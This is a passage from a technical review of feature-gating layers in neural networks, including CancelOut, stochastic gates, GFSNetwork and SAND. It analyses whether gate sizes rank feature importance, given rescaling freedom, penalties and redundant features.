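where $g_j$ is the gate on feature $j$. The penalty becomes enormous if all the gates are close to 0.5 and shrinks as they move away in either direction. This helps to separate features into kept and dropped. It is less helpful for ranking the kept ones, because the penalty favours pushing all of them towards 1, and it does so whether or not they are equally useful.

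The released code matches neither the published loss nor the benchmark's correction. The PyTorch layer has no penalty, so users who want one must add it to their own loss. The Keras layer by default adds 0.002 times the L1 norm of $w$ and 0.001 times its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). It has no variance term and doesn't divide by $N$. Both terms pull $w$ to zero, so the Keras layer also favours half-open gates. $\lambda_1$ multiplies the variance in the publication but the L1 norm in the Keras code, so settings copied from the publication have a different effect in Keras.

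So at least four different procedures go by the name of CancelOut:

| Version | Starting $w$ | Added to the prediction loss | Where the added terms push the gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | random draw plus $\beta$ | variance reward, L1 penalty | towards 0.5, and apart from each other |
| PyTorch code | 4 | nothing | nowhere |
| Keras code | 1 | L1 and L2 penalties | towards 0.5 |
| 2023 benchmark | 1 | variance reward (0.2), penalty on the sum (0.1) | towards 0, and apart from each other |

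A gate of 0.5 means different things in the Keras and PyTorch versions. In the Keras version, it may mean only that nothing counteracted the penalty. In the PyTorch version with no added penalty, the prediction loss must have pushed the gate down from 0.982, which is much better evidence that the network did better with less of the feature. Sun and colleagues note that layers of this type can be sensitive to regularisation (penalties like these) and to starting values. A published gate ranking is hard to interpret unless the penalties and starting values are also reported.

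### Choosing subsets of features

Borisov and colleagues tested a five-layer network with CancelOut as the input layer. They first checked whether the top-ranked features are good ones to keep. On the Australian Credit Approval data, where the task is to predict whether an application succeeds, they ranked the features with CancelOut, a random forest and gradient boosting (another method that combines many decision trees). They then gave the top features from each ranking to two other kinds of classifier, naive Bayes and a decision tree, and measured the area under the ROC curve for subsets of different sizes. Among small subsets, CancelOut's gave the best predictions, and its results varied about as much as those of the other rankings.

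The results on the Diabetes data, where the outcome is a number, were more mixed. With linear regression as the final model, CancelOut did worse than the other methods for subsets of fewer than three features and was competitive for larger ones. With decision trees, it did best for small subsets, although the errors fluctuated a lot with the number of features.

This is decent evidence that CancelOut can pick useful subsets on two datasets. It is much weaker evidence of which features the gated network relies on, because Borisov and colleagues scored other models rather than that network. Naive Bayes may predict well from five features that the gated network uses in quite different proportions. The score for a subset of five also doesn't depend on how the five are ranked. Comparing subsets of different sizes does test the ranking to some extent, but if several features carry similar information,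 many rankings will score about equally well.

*Development of a differential treatment selection model for depression* describes using CancelOut to spare patients and clinicians from collecting unnecessary data. The researchers trained a network with a CancelOut layer to predict remission, selected features by their scores, and then trained a final network without the layer on only those features. An automatic search over model settings chose how many features to keep. If the final network predicts well, the selected features are adequate for this purpose, even if the gates rank them in the wrong order.

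### Planted features

Borisov and colleagues next added two artificial features to the credit data. One was a near-copy of the outcome, made by adding some random noise to it, and the other was pure noise. When they averaged the gates over ten training runs, the near-copy ranked as the most important feature and the pure noise ranked low.

This test was worth doing because failing it would be a serious problem for the layer, but it is easy to pass. A simple correlation with the outcome would also find the near-copy, and the experiment checks only whether the planted features land at the two ends of the ranking. The ordinary features between them could come out in any order and the layer would still pass. We also can't learn much from the order they did come out in, because a network that has nearly been given the answer has little need for them.

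Averaging over ten runs also makes the result look steadier than it would to someone who trains the network only once. A count of the individual runs in which the noise feature ranked low would have been useful.

Testing the middle of the scale requires features of graded importance, like those in Hooker and Mentch's simulation.

### Comparison with SHAP and the lasso

Borisov and colleagues compared the gates with SHAP values and with the lasso on the Diabetes data. They report that the overall distribution of importance was comparable, with differences for age, sex and two blood measurements (s2 and s3). Those are four of the dataset's ten features, which seems like a lot for a comparison meant to show that CancelOut behaves like the other methods.

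We also can't tell from these differences whether CancelOut or the other two methods were wrong about age, because nobody knows the right ranking for these data. The lasso describes a linear model, not the gated network. And if s2 and s3 overlap with the other blood measurements, each method may divide the importance among them differently, as happened with the duplicated thermometer reading. Shuffling age in the gated network would have shown how much that network depended on age.

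### Maps of handwritten digits

In the last experiment, which has no outcome to predict, Borisov and colleagues put a CancelOut layer in front of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The inputs were MNIST images of handwritten digits, with one gate for each pixel. They trained the autoencoder on all the digits, and then separately on only zeros, only threes and only eights. Displayed as images, the gate values highlighted what Borisov and colleagues call the most relevant regions in all four cases.

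Such maps are plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but at least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. The gradient on a gate contains the factor $x_j$. Pixels near the border of these images are almost always black, and if black is coded as 0, the reconstruction error gives their gates no gradient. These gates stay at their starting value unless a penalty moves them. Because gates can respond to the error only where there is ink, a map of the gates will tend to show where people draw zeros or eights, even if the differences between the gates on inked pixels mean nothing. A map of each pixel's average brightness would be a sensible comparison. A better test would be to blank out pixels with high gates and pixels with low gates, in areas with similar amounts of ink, and compare how much the reconstruction worsens.

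## Whether a larger gate means a larger contribution

Borisov and colleagues derive their theorem, that gate values indicate contributions to the output, from two lemmas:

1. If a gate is 0, its feature does not affect the network's output.
2. If a gate is close to 0, the gradient on its parameter $w$ is also close to 0.

The first lemma is true, because a network that always receives 0 in place of blood pressure can't use blood pressure. But a sigmoid gate never reaches 0, and the lemma doesn't hold for gates that are only small. A gate of 0.018 shrinks a feature to 1.8% of its size, and a downstream weight of 55 restores it to about its original size.

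The second lemma also holds for a sigmoid, as long as the other factors in the gradient have ordinary sizes. However, it concerns how fast a gate moves, which is a different matter from how much the feature contributes. The sigmoid has the same slope at 0.982 as at 0.018, so if a small gradient were a sign of a small contribution, the widest gates would look as useless as the narrowest. (Just before this lemma, Borisov and colleagues write that the gradient is 0 when $w$ itself is 0. For a sigmoid, that is where the slope is largest.)

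Neither lemma compares a gate of 0.9 with a gate of 0.7, and the theorem needs exactly that comparison. Their own example shows the gap. They take a small network with one hidden unit and no nonlinear functions, whose output is $\sum_j \theta_j x_j$ with

$$\theta_j = u\,v_j\,\sigma(w_j),$$

where $v_j$ is the weight from feature $j$ to the hidden unit and $u$ is the weight from that unit to the output. They point out that this is a linear regression and conclude that CancelOut ranks features much as linear models do. But a linear model ranks features by $\theta_j$, and the gate is only one of its factors. All features share $u$, but each has its own $v_j$.

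Borisov and colleagues came close to noticing this when they conceded in a remark that a gate carries no useful information if all the downstream weights of its feature are zero. They recommend putting many units in the next layer to make this unlikely. That addresses weights of exactly zero, but extra units don't solve the milder form of the problem, where a feature's downstream weights are all small.

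### Rescaling freedom

Suppose a linear model uses two standardised features as follows:

| | Gate | Downstream weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Blood pressure | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |

An increase of one standard deviation changes the prediction by 0.18 for age and by 0.8 for blood pressure, even though age has by far the largest gate. If the features are independent and the model fits well, shuffling blood pressure raises the squared error about 20 times as much as shuffling age.

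If the gates are instead 0.2 for age and 0.9 for blood pressure, and the downstream weights are 0.9 and 0.889, the products are still 0.18 and 0.8. Every prediction is the same as before, but the gate ranking has reversed.

This works in any network whose gated features enter a linear layer. Multiply one gate $g_j$ by $c$ and divide all of that feature's downstream weights $v_{kj}$ by $c$. The feature's term in the sum $a_k$ that unit $k$ computes is unchanged:

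$$\frac{v_{kj}}{c}\,(c\,g_j)\,x_j = v_{kj}\,g_j\,x_j.$$

Every $a_k$ stays the same for every case. The later layers receive only the $a_k$, so the output also stays the same, regardless of the number of layers or their nonlinear functions. The only restriction is that $c\,g_j$ must lie between 0 and 1.

One can do this separately for each feature, so the gates can take any values between 0 and 1, in any order, without changing any prediction. Softmax gates have the same problem, because they can take any positive values that sum to one. Shuffling a feature or calculating its Shapley value gives the same result in all of these versions, since both depend only on the predictions.

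Ordinary networks already have some freedom of this kind. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, study networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. Multiplying everything that enters such a unit by a positive number and dividing everything that leaves it by the same number doesn't change the network's output. Their definition fixes the scaling factors for the inputs at 1, because the inputs are data and there are no earlier weights to compensate for a change. A layer of gates supplies those earlier weights, so it creates a freedom that the network without gates doesn't have.

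So the trained function alone can't determine a ranking by gate value. If the ranking is useful, it must be because of how training picks one of the many networks that compute the same function.

### The same problem in channel pruning

*Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) described this problem two years before CancelOut appeared. Image networks compute many filtered versions of a picture, called channels, and channel pruning removes some of them to save memory and computation. Liu, Li and colleagues multiply each channel by a learned factor, put an L1 penalty on the factors and remove the channels with the smallest ones. They warn that such factors would normally be "not meaningful" as a measure of importance, because shrinking a factor and enlarging the weights can give the same result. Deshmukh and colleagues cite them for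 this concern.

Liu and colleagues address this by using the learned factor in batch normalization, which subtracts a channel's average, divides by its standard deviation and then multiplies by the factor. Enlarging the weights before the factor has no effect, because the values it multiplies are always rescaled to a standard size, but the weights after it can still compensate for a change in the factor.

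Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, point out that the output doesn't change if one multiplies batch normalization's scaling factors and added constants by $\alpha$ and divides the next layer's weights by $\alpha$. They also question the assumption that smaller weights matter less. It comes from linear regression, where it holds only if one first standardises the predictors.

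A penalty on weights may also accomplish nothing. In a chain of linear layers with an L1 penalty on every second layer, one can multiply the unpenalised layers by a large number and divide the penalised ones by the same number. This makes the penalty as small as one likes, but the output stays the same and no weight becomes zero.

Ye and colleagues use this freedom before pruning a trained ResNet-101 image classifier, multiplying the factors by 0.01 and the weights that follow by 100. The penalty then drives the factors to zero much sooner, and pruning takes only about 5 to 10 passes through the data. The same channel in the same network can thus have a factor of 0.5 or 0.005.

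Ye and colleagues nevertheless prune by these factors, for two reasons. Each factor multiplies a normalised quantity, which makes factors comparable between layers, and the next layer is also normalised, which keeps scale changes from carrying over. The second reason seems to cover only changes to a whole layer. One can still shrink a single channel's factor and enlarge the next layer's weights on that channel, and normalisation won't undo this. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a strong theoretical guarantee. But they remove only channels whose factor has reached exactly 0, which is the one case that CancelOut's first lemma covers. They cut ResNet-101 from 44.7 to 17.3 million parameters, while its error rose from 23.6% to 25.4%.

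Some recent methods still score by size. *DTKDP* (Li, Zhang and Achim, 2026) shrinks networks that detect ships in radar images. It holds the batch normalization factor at 1 and uses a gate instead. For units in fully connected layers, it starts the gate at the typical size of the unit's incoming weights and divides those weights by it. After training with an L1 penalty on the gates, it removes the channels and units with the smallest gates. The score doesn't include outgoing weights. *Structured Channel Network Pruning with Bi-Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2026) splits each weight matrix into two factors and scores a channel by the size of its row in the first. It then rescales each layer's scores to run from 0 to 1, which helps to compare layers but can't correct the order within a layer.

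These methods compress networks well. Li and colleagues removed 87.5% to 91.8% of the parameters, and accuracy changed by between −2.4% and +0.7%. But they then retrained the smaller networks with two full-size networks as teachers, and retraining can recover much of the accuracy lost by removing the wrong channels. So these results are only weak evidence that the smallest gates belonged to the least important channels.

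*Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, for networks with feedback connections. It reports that scores derived from noise were substantially better than weight sizes at identifying which connections to keep. But the advantage was small when the researchers used the sizes as probabilities of keeping a connection and rescaled the remaining connections, so size clearly contains some information about which to keep.

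There is less evidence for gates on input features. In *FairFS*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined a trained model that predicts clicks on advertisements and found that gate sizes didn't match the amplification in the next layer. They call this "layer bias" and attribute it to later nonlinear layers, though a linear layer is enough to cause it. One model isn't enough to show how common or how large the mismatch usually is.

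Wang and colleagues also ran a one-week test on an advertising platform. They compared features chosen by their own method, which uses gradients from the whole network, with those chosen by AutoField, a gate-based method. Revenue per thousand ad views rose by 1.35% in one application and didn't change in the other. Their method differs from AutoField in several ways, so layer bias may account for only part of the gain.

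### Penalties that settle the size of a gate

However, people rarely train a network on prediction error alone. They often also penalize the gates and apply weight decay, which penalizes the squares of the other weights. Two equivalent networks make the same errors but can have different penalties, so training tends to favor the one with the smaller total penalty.

Let $v$ be the vector of one feature's downstream weights and let $W = g\,v$ be its effective weights, which are what the first layer really applies to the feature. Rescaling changes $g$ and $v$ but not $W$. Write $|W|$ for the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the penalty is $m$ times the gate plus $k$ times the squared length of $v$, the feature costs

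$$m\,g + k\,|v|^2 = m\,g + \frac{k\,|W|^2}{g^2}.$$

Closing the gate lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where the derivative, $m - 2k|W|^2/g^3$, is zero, which gives

$$g = \left(\frac{2k\,|W|^2}{m}\right)^{1/3},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. (A sigmoid gate only approaches 1.) With $2k/m = 1$, it works out like this:

| Length of $W$ | Gate | Length of $v$ |
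|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

This partly justifies ranking features by gate size, because a larger gate does mean larger effective weights once training with both penalties is complete. But effective weights four times as large give a gate only 2.5 times as large. All features with $|W|$ of 1 or more are practically tied, and those may be the features a researcher most wants to rank. Doubling $k/m$ increases every gate below the cap by 26%, so a cutoff such as 0.5 has no fixed meaning.

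The argument requires both penalties. Without the gate penalty, the remaining penalty is $k|W|^2/g^2$, which keeps falling as the gate opens, so every gate drifts open. Without the weight penalty, the remaining penalty is $m\,g$, so every gate drifts shut while its downstream weights grow to compensate. In both cases, the ranking depends on how far each gate had moved when training stopped. Replacing the gate penalty with CancelOut's L1 penalty on $w$ instead produces a gate of exactly 0.5 for every feature whose $|W|^2$ is below $m/4k$.

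If there are no penalties at all, the starting values matter a great deal. Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, analyse gates without a sigmoid, where a learned number $\gamma$ multiplies a vector of weights $v$. They show that if gradient descent takes very small steps and there is no penalty, $|v|^2 - \gamma^2$ never changes. For a sigmoid gate, the same calculation shows that the constant quantity is

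$$w + e^{w} - \tfrac{1}{2}|v|^2.$$

A gate can therefore open only if its downstream weights grow. If all features start with the same $w$ and the same $|v|$, the gates end up in the same order as the effective weights, but the differences can be tiny. If $|v|^2$ grows by 1 for a useful feature, a gate that started at $w = 4$ moves from 0.9820 to 0.9822, and one that started at $w = 0$ moves from 0.50 to 0.56. Random differences in the starting weights could easily hide a change of 0.0002. This law doesn't hold for Adam, the optimiser that Borisov and colleagues used, so their gates may move further and less predictably.

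Adding penalties doesn't bring the gates to their final values immediately either. For one gate with a squared penalty of strength $\lambda$ on both factors, Kolb and colleagues find that the imbalance between the factors shrinks like $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where $t$ is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. With $\lambda = 0.0001$ and a learning rate of 0.01, halving the imbalance takes about 350,000 steps, which is longer than many training runs.

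### Factorised weights and the lasso

Statisticians know a version of this result from linear regression. *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization* (2016) replaces each coefficient $\beta$ by a product $uv$ and adds the penalty $\lambda(u^2 + v^2)/2$. The data determine only the product, so $u$ can grow while $v$ shrinks without changing the fit, as with a gate and its downstream weight. *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) explains that the average of $u^2$ and $v^2$ is at least $|uv|$, with equality when $|u| = |v|$. The smallest possible penalty for a given $\beta$ is therefore $\lambda|\beta|$, the lasso's L1 penalty.

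If a gate multiplies a whole vector of weights, the same argument gives a penalty proportional to $|W|$. This is the group lasso, which either sets all of a feature's weights to zero or keeps the feature. Balancing the two factors gives $g = |v| = \sqrt{|W|}$. Kolb and colleagues prove that the gated and penalised problems have the same local minima. With more gates, for a total of $D$ factors, the penalty becomes $|W|^{2/D}$.

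The cube root in the earlier formula corresponds to $D = 3$, because an L1 penalty on one gate is equivalent to squared penalties on two gates whose product is that gate. When the gate takes the value that minimizes the total penalty, that penalty is $1.5\,m\,g$, which is proportional to $|W|^{2/3}$.

Hidden units behave similarly. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) shows that weight decay on a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors amounts to a penalty on the product of their lengths. *PathProx* (2022) uses the same fact and fixes one vector's length at 1, so the other's length equals the product.

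This is a good argument for using gates with suitable penalties to select features, because the gated network then solves a well-understood statistical problem. It is a weaker argument for reading importance from the gates, which are at best a compressed version of $|W|$. Anyone with the trained network can calculate $|W|$ directly by multiplying each gate by the length of its downstream weight vector, and rescaling doesn't affect the result.

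Unlike the group lasso penalty, $|W|^{2/3}$ rises infinitely steeply from zero, so for very small weights it always outweighs the reduction in prediction error. A closed gate is therefore a local minimum for every feature, even an essential one, and a useful feature whose effective weights come close to zero early in training may never recover.

### From effective weights to contributions

Even if the gates rank features by $|W|$, that ranking is only as good a guide to contribution as $|W|$ itself. The best case is a linear model with one output and independent features of variance 1. In that case, retraining without a feature raises the squared error by $W^2$, and the gate is proportional to the cube root of $W^2$. Gates below the cap therefore rank features correctly, but a feature with a gate of 0.5 contributes eight times as much as one with a gate of 0.25.

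If the features aren't standardised, the choice of units changes the gates. Suppose a model has an effective weight of 0.3 on blood pressure in kilopascals. To make the same predictions from millimetres of mercury, it needs a weight of 0.04. With $2k/m = 1$, the formula gives a gate of 0.45 for kilopascals and 0.12 for millimetres of mercury. *AC-SINDy* (Racioppo, 2026), which searches for equations that describe how systems change over time, addresses the same problem with coefficients inside a network. It divides each feature by its standard deviation. Unlike batch normalization, it doesn't then apply a learned scale, because the scale and the coefficient could again change together without affecting the predictions.

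Correlation between features makes the gate ranking harder to interpret, even when the features are standardised. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical copies and need a combined weight of 1. On the $|W|^{2/3}$ scale, the penalty is $2 \times 0.5^{2/3} = 1.26$ if the weight is split equally and 1 if it is all on one copy. The penalties therefore favour one open gate and one closed gate, and which copy has the open gate depends on chance. The ranking correctly shows that the trained model uses only one copy, but it does not show which measurement to keep collecting.

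*Feature Selection Based on a Sparse Neural Network Layer with Normalizing Constraints* (Bugata and Drotár, 2020) requires assumptions about both scale and correlation for its selection layer. The layer constrains the absolute weights entering each selecting unit to sum to at most 1, and the unit's output to have a variance of at least 1. If the features are standardised and no two are perfectly correlated, mixing them lowers the variance below 1. So if training satisfies the constraints exactly, each unit selects a single feature with a weight of 1 or −1, and there are no intermediate weights to interpret.

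Nonlinear effects are harder to deal with, because weights measure how steeply a unit responds to a feature, which can differ from how much the prediction changes overall. Suppose the risk of readmission jumps by one percentage point when a patient's temperature passes 38 degrees, and rises steadily by ten points per standard deviation of age. The network needs large weights on temperature to produce the sharp jump, but only moderate ones on age. Temperature can then get the larger gate even though age changes the predictions far more, unless the penalties are strong enough to blur the jump. Interactions complicate this further, because the effect of one feature's weights then depends on the values of other features.

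## Gates trained to close completely

Rescaling the downstream weights cannot compensate for a gate of exactly 0, because any weight multiplied by 0 is 0. A closed fixed gate therefore proves that the model ignores the feature, unless the feature can also reach the model by another path, as it can in UnicoLab's layer. A fully open gate does not prove that the model uses the feature, because the feature's downstream weights may be zero.

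Selecting features therefore only requires each gate to be open or closed, while ranking them requires the sizes of the open gates to reflect how important each feature is.

### Charging for open gates

A direct way to make gates close is to add a fixed price $\lambda$ to the loss for every gate that isn't 0:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_j \mathbf{1}[g_j \neq 0].$$

The sum, which statisticians call the L0 norm, is the number of open gates. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) point out in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* that this penalty, unlike the lasso's L1 penalty, doesn't shrink the values that stay nonzero. The penalty is the same for a gate of 0.9 as for a gate of 0.2.

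Gradient descent can't minimise a penalty on the number of nonzero gates. Moving a gate from 0.9 to 0.2 leaves that number unchanged, so the penalty's gradient is zero until the gate closes completely. Trying every combination isn't practical either, since 39 features have about 550 billion subsets.

The usual solution is to make the gates random during training. Suppose gate $j$ is 1 with probability $\pi_j$ and 0 otherwise. The expected number of open gates is the sum of the $\pi_j$, which gradient descent can reduce smoothly. The prediction loss is harder to reduce because its slope in $\pi_j$ is the average loss with gate $j$ open minus the average loss with it closed, over all combinations of the other gates. *Feature Selection Using Stochastic Gates* (Yamada, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2020) notes that an estimate of this slope from a few random draws can have the wrong sign. Researchers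 therefore use random gates that can also take values between 0 and 1, so that ordinary gradients can pass through them.

### Gumbel-sigmoid gates

Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, describe a continuous stand-in for random choices. For a choice between on and off, it amounts to adding noise to $w$ before applying the sigmoid:

$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{w + \log u - \log(1-u)}{\tau}\right).$$

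Here $u$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 at each training step, and $\log u - \log(1-u)$ is "logistic" noise. The number $\tau$ is the temperature. People call the result a binary concrete gate or a Gumbel-sigmoid gate. With $w = 1$, four draws look like this:

| $u$ | $w$ + noise | gate at $\tau = 2$ | gate at $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.20 | 0.35 | 0.00001 |
| 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
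| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.99995 |
| 0.9 | 3.20 | 0.83 | 1.00000 |

At the high temperature every gate is partly open, and at the low temperature most are almost fully open or closed. *Neural Feature Governance* (2026) derives that the probability of a gate being above 0.5 is $\sigma(w)$, here 73%, at any temperature.

A low temperature makes training harder because most draws give $w$ almost no gradient. The gate's sensitivity to $w$ is $g(1-g)/\tau$, which for $u = 0.5$ is 0.12 at the high temperature and 0.0005 at the low one. A common approach is therefore to start at a high temperature and lower it gradually.

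Even a cold Gumbel-sigmoid gate never reaches exactly 0. Louizos and colleagues solve this by stretching the gate's range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clipping it to between 0 and 1. They call this the hard concrete distribution, and the probability that such a gate is open has a simple formula:

$$P(g > 0) = \sigma\!\left(w - \tau \log\tfrac{0.1}{1.1}\right) \approx \sigma(w + 2.4\,\tau).$$

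*DPMA* (2026), a method for compressing networks made of many specialised subnetworks, still uses this design, with temperature $\tau = 2/3$. During training, a gate at $w = 0$ is then open in 83% of draws. The finished network uses no noise, and its gate is exactly 0 whenever $w$ is below about −2.4. At that threshold, the gate was still open in 31% of training draws, so the finished network can completely exclude a feature that it often received during training.

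### Stochastic gates

Yamada and colleagues use a simpler gate. They add Gaussian noise to a learned number $\mu$ and clip the result:

$$g = \max(0, \min(1, \mu + \epsilon)), \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

In this formula $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, not the sigmoid function. The gate is open when $\mu + \epsilon$ is positive, which has probability $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of these probabilities. With their choice of $\sigma = 0.5$, the numbers are:

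| $\mu$ | probability that the gate is open | probability that it is exactly 1 | gate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.023 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.999 | 0.841 | 1 |

Every gate starts at $\mu = 0.5$. Lowering $\mu$ from there to 0 reduces the penalty by $0.34\lambda$, while lowering it from 1.5 to 1 reduces the penalty by only $0.02\lambda$, so the penalty has little effect on wide-open gates. Setting $\sigma = 0.5$ makes the penalty as steep as possible at the starting point, which helps remove useless features early.

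The noise also allows a closed gate to reopen. Without it, a gate that reaches 0 receives no gradient and stays shut for the rest of training. A noisy gate at $\mu = -0.5$ still opens in about one draw in six, and if the feature turns out to be useful, the gradient can raise $\mu$ again. In one run, Yamada and colleagues saw a useful feature's gate reopen after 4,000 passes through the data.

They prefer Gaussian noise to the logistic noise of hard concrete gates. Logistic noise has heavier tails, which they argue make the gradients more variable, so that different runs select different features. It isn't obvious why the tails should matter so much, since clipping turns every extreme draw into 0 or 1. At the middle of their ranges, the two kinds of gate also close about equally often (16% of draws for the stochastic gate and 17% for the hard concrete gate with *DPMA*'s settings).

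The experiments are more convincing than this explanation. Yamada and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten threes from eights using about six pixels, with 20 random starts for each kind of gate. The stochastic gates chose pixels much more consistently across starts, and the number of pixels they chose had a variance of 1, compared with 3.8 for hard concrete gates. Accuracy was similar, at 92.4% and 91.7%.

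Their other tests mostly involve finding a few useful features among many useless ones:

- In a linear regression with 64 features, ten of them useful, stochastic gates needed fewer samples than the lasso to find the right ten. A version without noise came in between.
- On two artificial datasets with five useful features and 495 useless ones, stochastic gates were the best at separating the two groups. They ranked the useful features about as well as methods based on decision trees.
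- In another test, the label depended on whether two yes/no features differed, so neither feature was informative alone. Stochastic gates ranked both at the top, as did hard concrete gates and the tree methods.
- For breast cancer survival, the gated network kept two of 221 features and scored 0.633 on the concordance index, where guessing scores 0.5. The same kind of network without gates scored 0.612 using all 221, and a lasso model scored 0.580 using 44.

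The results support using stochastic gates to choose small, useful sets of features, but they provide less evidence about the sizes of the open gates. Yamada and colleagues report that the gates in their synthetic experiments all ended at 0 or 1, so the gates don't rank the selected features. For data with a weak signal, they recommend stopping training early and dropping features whose gates are below a cutoff such as 0.5. The network may well be using a feature whose gate is 0.4, in which case it stops using that feature only when someone sets the gate to 0.

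*GRAFT* (2026), a method for predicting survival times, uses the same gates. It applies each random draw to a whole batch of patients to learn "population-level feature importance". Sharing the draw makes the selection apply to the whole population, but the open and closed gates still don't measure how much each feature matters.

For linear models, Jana, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *Support recovery with Projected Stochastic Gates* that with enough data the method finds exactly the features with nonzero coefficients, if the user knows how many there are. Their procedure picks the features with the largest products of gate and weight, so even in this case it doesn't rank features by the gate alone.

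### GFSNetwork

*GFSNetwork* (Wydmański and Śmieja, 2025) uses Gumbel-sigmoid gates, but a small network computes every feature's $w$ from one learned vector, so $w$ isn't stored separately for each feature. The vector is the same for every case, so the gates are fixed. A second network makes predictions from the gated features, and the penalty is the average gate value times $\lambda$.

The temperature starts at 2.0 and falls by 0.3% after each pass through the data, so it is still 0.81 after 300 passes and takes about 1,000 to reach 0.1. While the gates are soft, rescaling can still lower the penalty. After training, GFSNetwork finishes closing the gates with a cutoff, keeping the features with $\sigma(w)$ above 0.5 and dropping the rest.

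The published formula makes the cutoff slightly inconsistent with training. Logistic noise is the difference between two draws of Gumbel noise, but the formula adds only one draw. As a result, a gate with $w = -0.2$ is above 0.5 in 56% of training draws, yet the cutoff drops its feature. This should matter only for borderline features.

Wydmański and Śmieja tested GFSNetwork on seven classification datasets, adding artificial features until they made up half of the total. When the added features were random noise or corrupted copies of real features, GFSNetwork had the best median rank (2.0) of 11 approaches. Its median rank fell to 7.0, no better than using every feature, when the added features were products of real ones. They attribute this drop to redundancy, because the products repeat information already in the original features.

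They also tried it on 24 datasets of genetic material from microbes, with several hundred features each. It kept 5.8% of the features on average. A random forest trained on the selected features did at least as well as one trained on all of them in 18 of the 24 datasets, according to their results table (they write 17 in the text). In one of the other six, the score fell from 0.817 to 0.533. As with CancelOut's credit data, these scores come from another model, not the gated network.

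### SAND

SAND deals with the rescaling problem more directly. Pad, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *SAND*, replace whatever a gate removes with noise:

$$\tilde{x}_j = a_j x_j + (1-a_j) z_j, \qquad \sum_j a_j^2 = k.$$

The gain $a_j$ acts as the gate, $z_j$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the user chooses $k$, the number of features to keep. The layer rescales the gains to satisfy the constraint, so there is no penalty to tune. Pad and colleagues observe that without the noise, the first layer's weights would compensate for the gains.

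Their formula for linear regression makes it possible to check whether the noise prevents this. If $W$ is the effective weight (the gain times the downstream weight), the noise adds

$$\sigma^2 W^2 \left(\frac{1}{a}-1\right)^2$$

to the squared error. Take a standardised feature with a true coefficient of 1, and $\sigma = 1.5$ as in their main experiments:

| Gain | Error if the weights fully undo the gain | Best effective weight | Error at the best weight |
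|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 36 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

A larger downstream weight amplifies the noise as much as the signal, so fully undoing a gain of 0.5 gives a larger error than ignoring the feature, which gives an error of 1. The noise therefore stops later layers from fully undoing a small gain, at least in linear regression.

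The protection is weaker in a nonlinear network. Suppose a yes/no feature has the values 1 and −1 and a gain of 0.8. The network receives 0.8 or −0.8 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The sign gives the right value 99.6% of the time, so almost no information is lost. With a gain of 0.5, the sign is right only 75% of the time.

Pad and colleagues also argue that the noise drives $k$ gains to 1 and the others to 0. They observed this clustering in practice, but their mathematical argument for linear regression doesn't hold in every case. If $y = x_1 + x_2$, with independent features and $k = 1$, gains of 1 and 0 leave an error of 1, but gains of 0.71 each leave an error of only 0.56. Training therefore favours two partly open gates. SAND's last step keeps the $k$ largest gains and sets the others to 0, which in this example would remove one of two features that the network was using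 equally.

The constraint also makes an open gate weak evidence that a feature is useful. If the constraint requires ten features and only six are useful, four useless ones will probably end up with gains near 1.

In tests on nine datasets, SAND performed about as well as four other selection methods, although it did not retrain its network after selecting features and they did. With 60 of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits, it reached 96.2% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network given all the pixels. It had the lowest error of the five methods at predicting Californian house prices from three features. On Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 features, it reached 73.2% accuracy, while the best method reached 86.2%.

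### Two copies of one feature

In the earlier example, the outcome was $x_1 + 0.3x_3$ and $x_2$ was an exact copy of $x_1$. Opening the gates on $x_3$ and either $x_1$ or $x_2$ gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. Opening all three raises the penalty to $3\lambda$ without improving the predictions, so training should close the gate on $x_1$ or $x_2$. Which one it closes depends on the starting values and the noise.

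If training closes the gate on $x_1$, the model ignores $x_1$, even though $x_1$ is part of the rule that produced the outcome. So a closed gate shows that this model doesn't use the feature, but the feature may still be relevant to the outcome.

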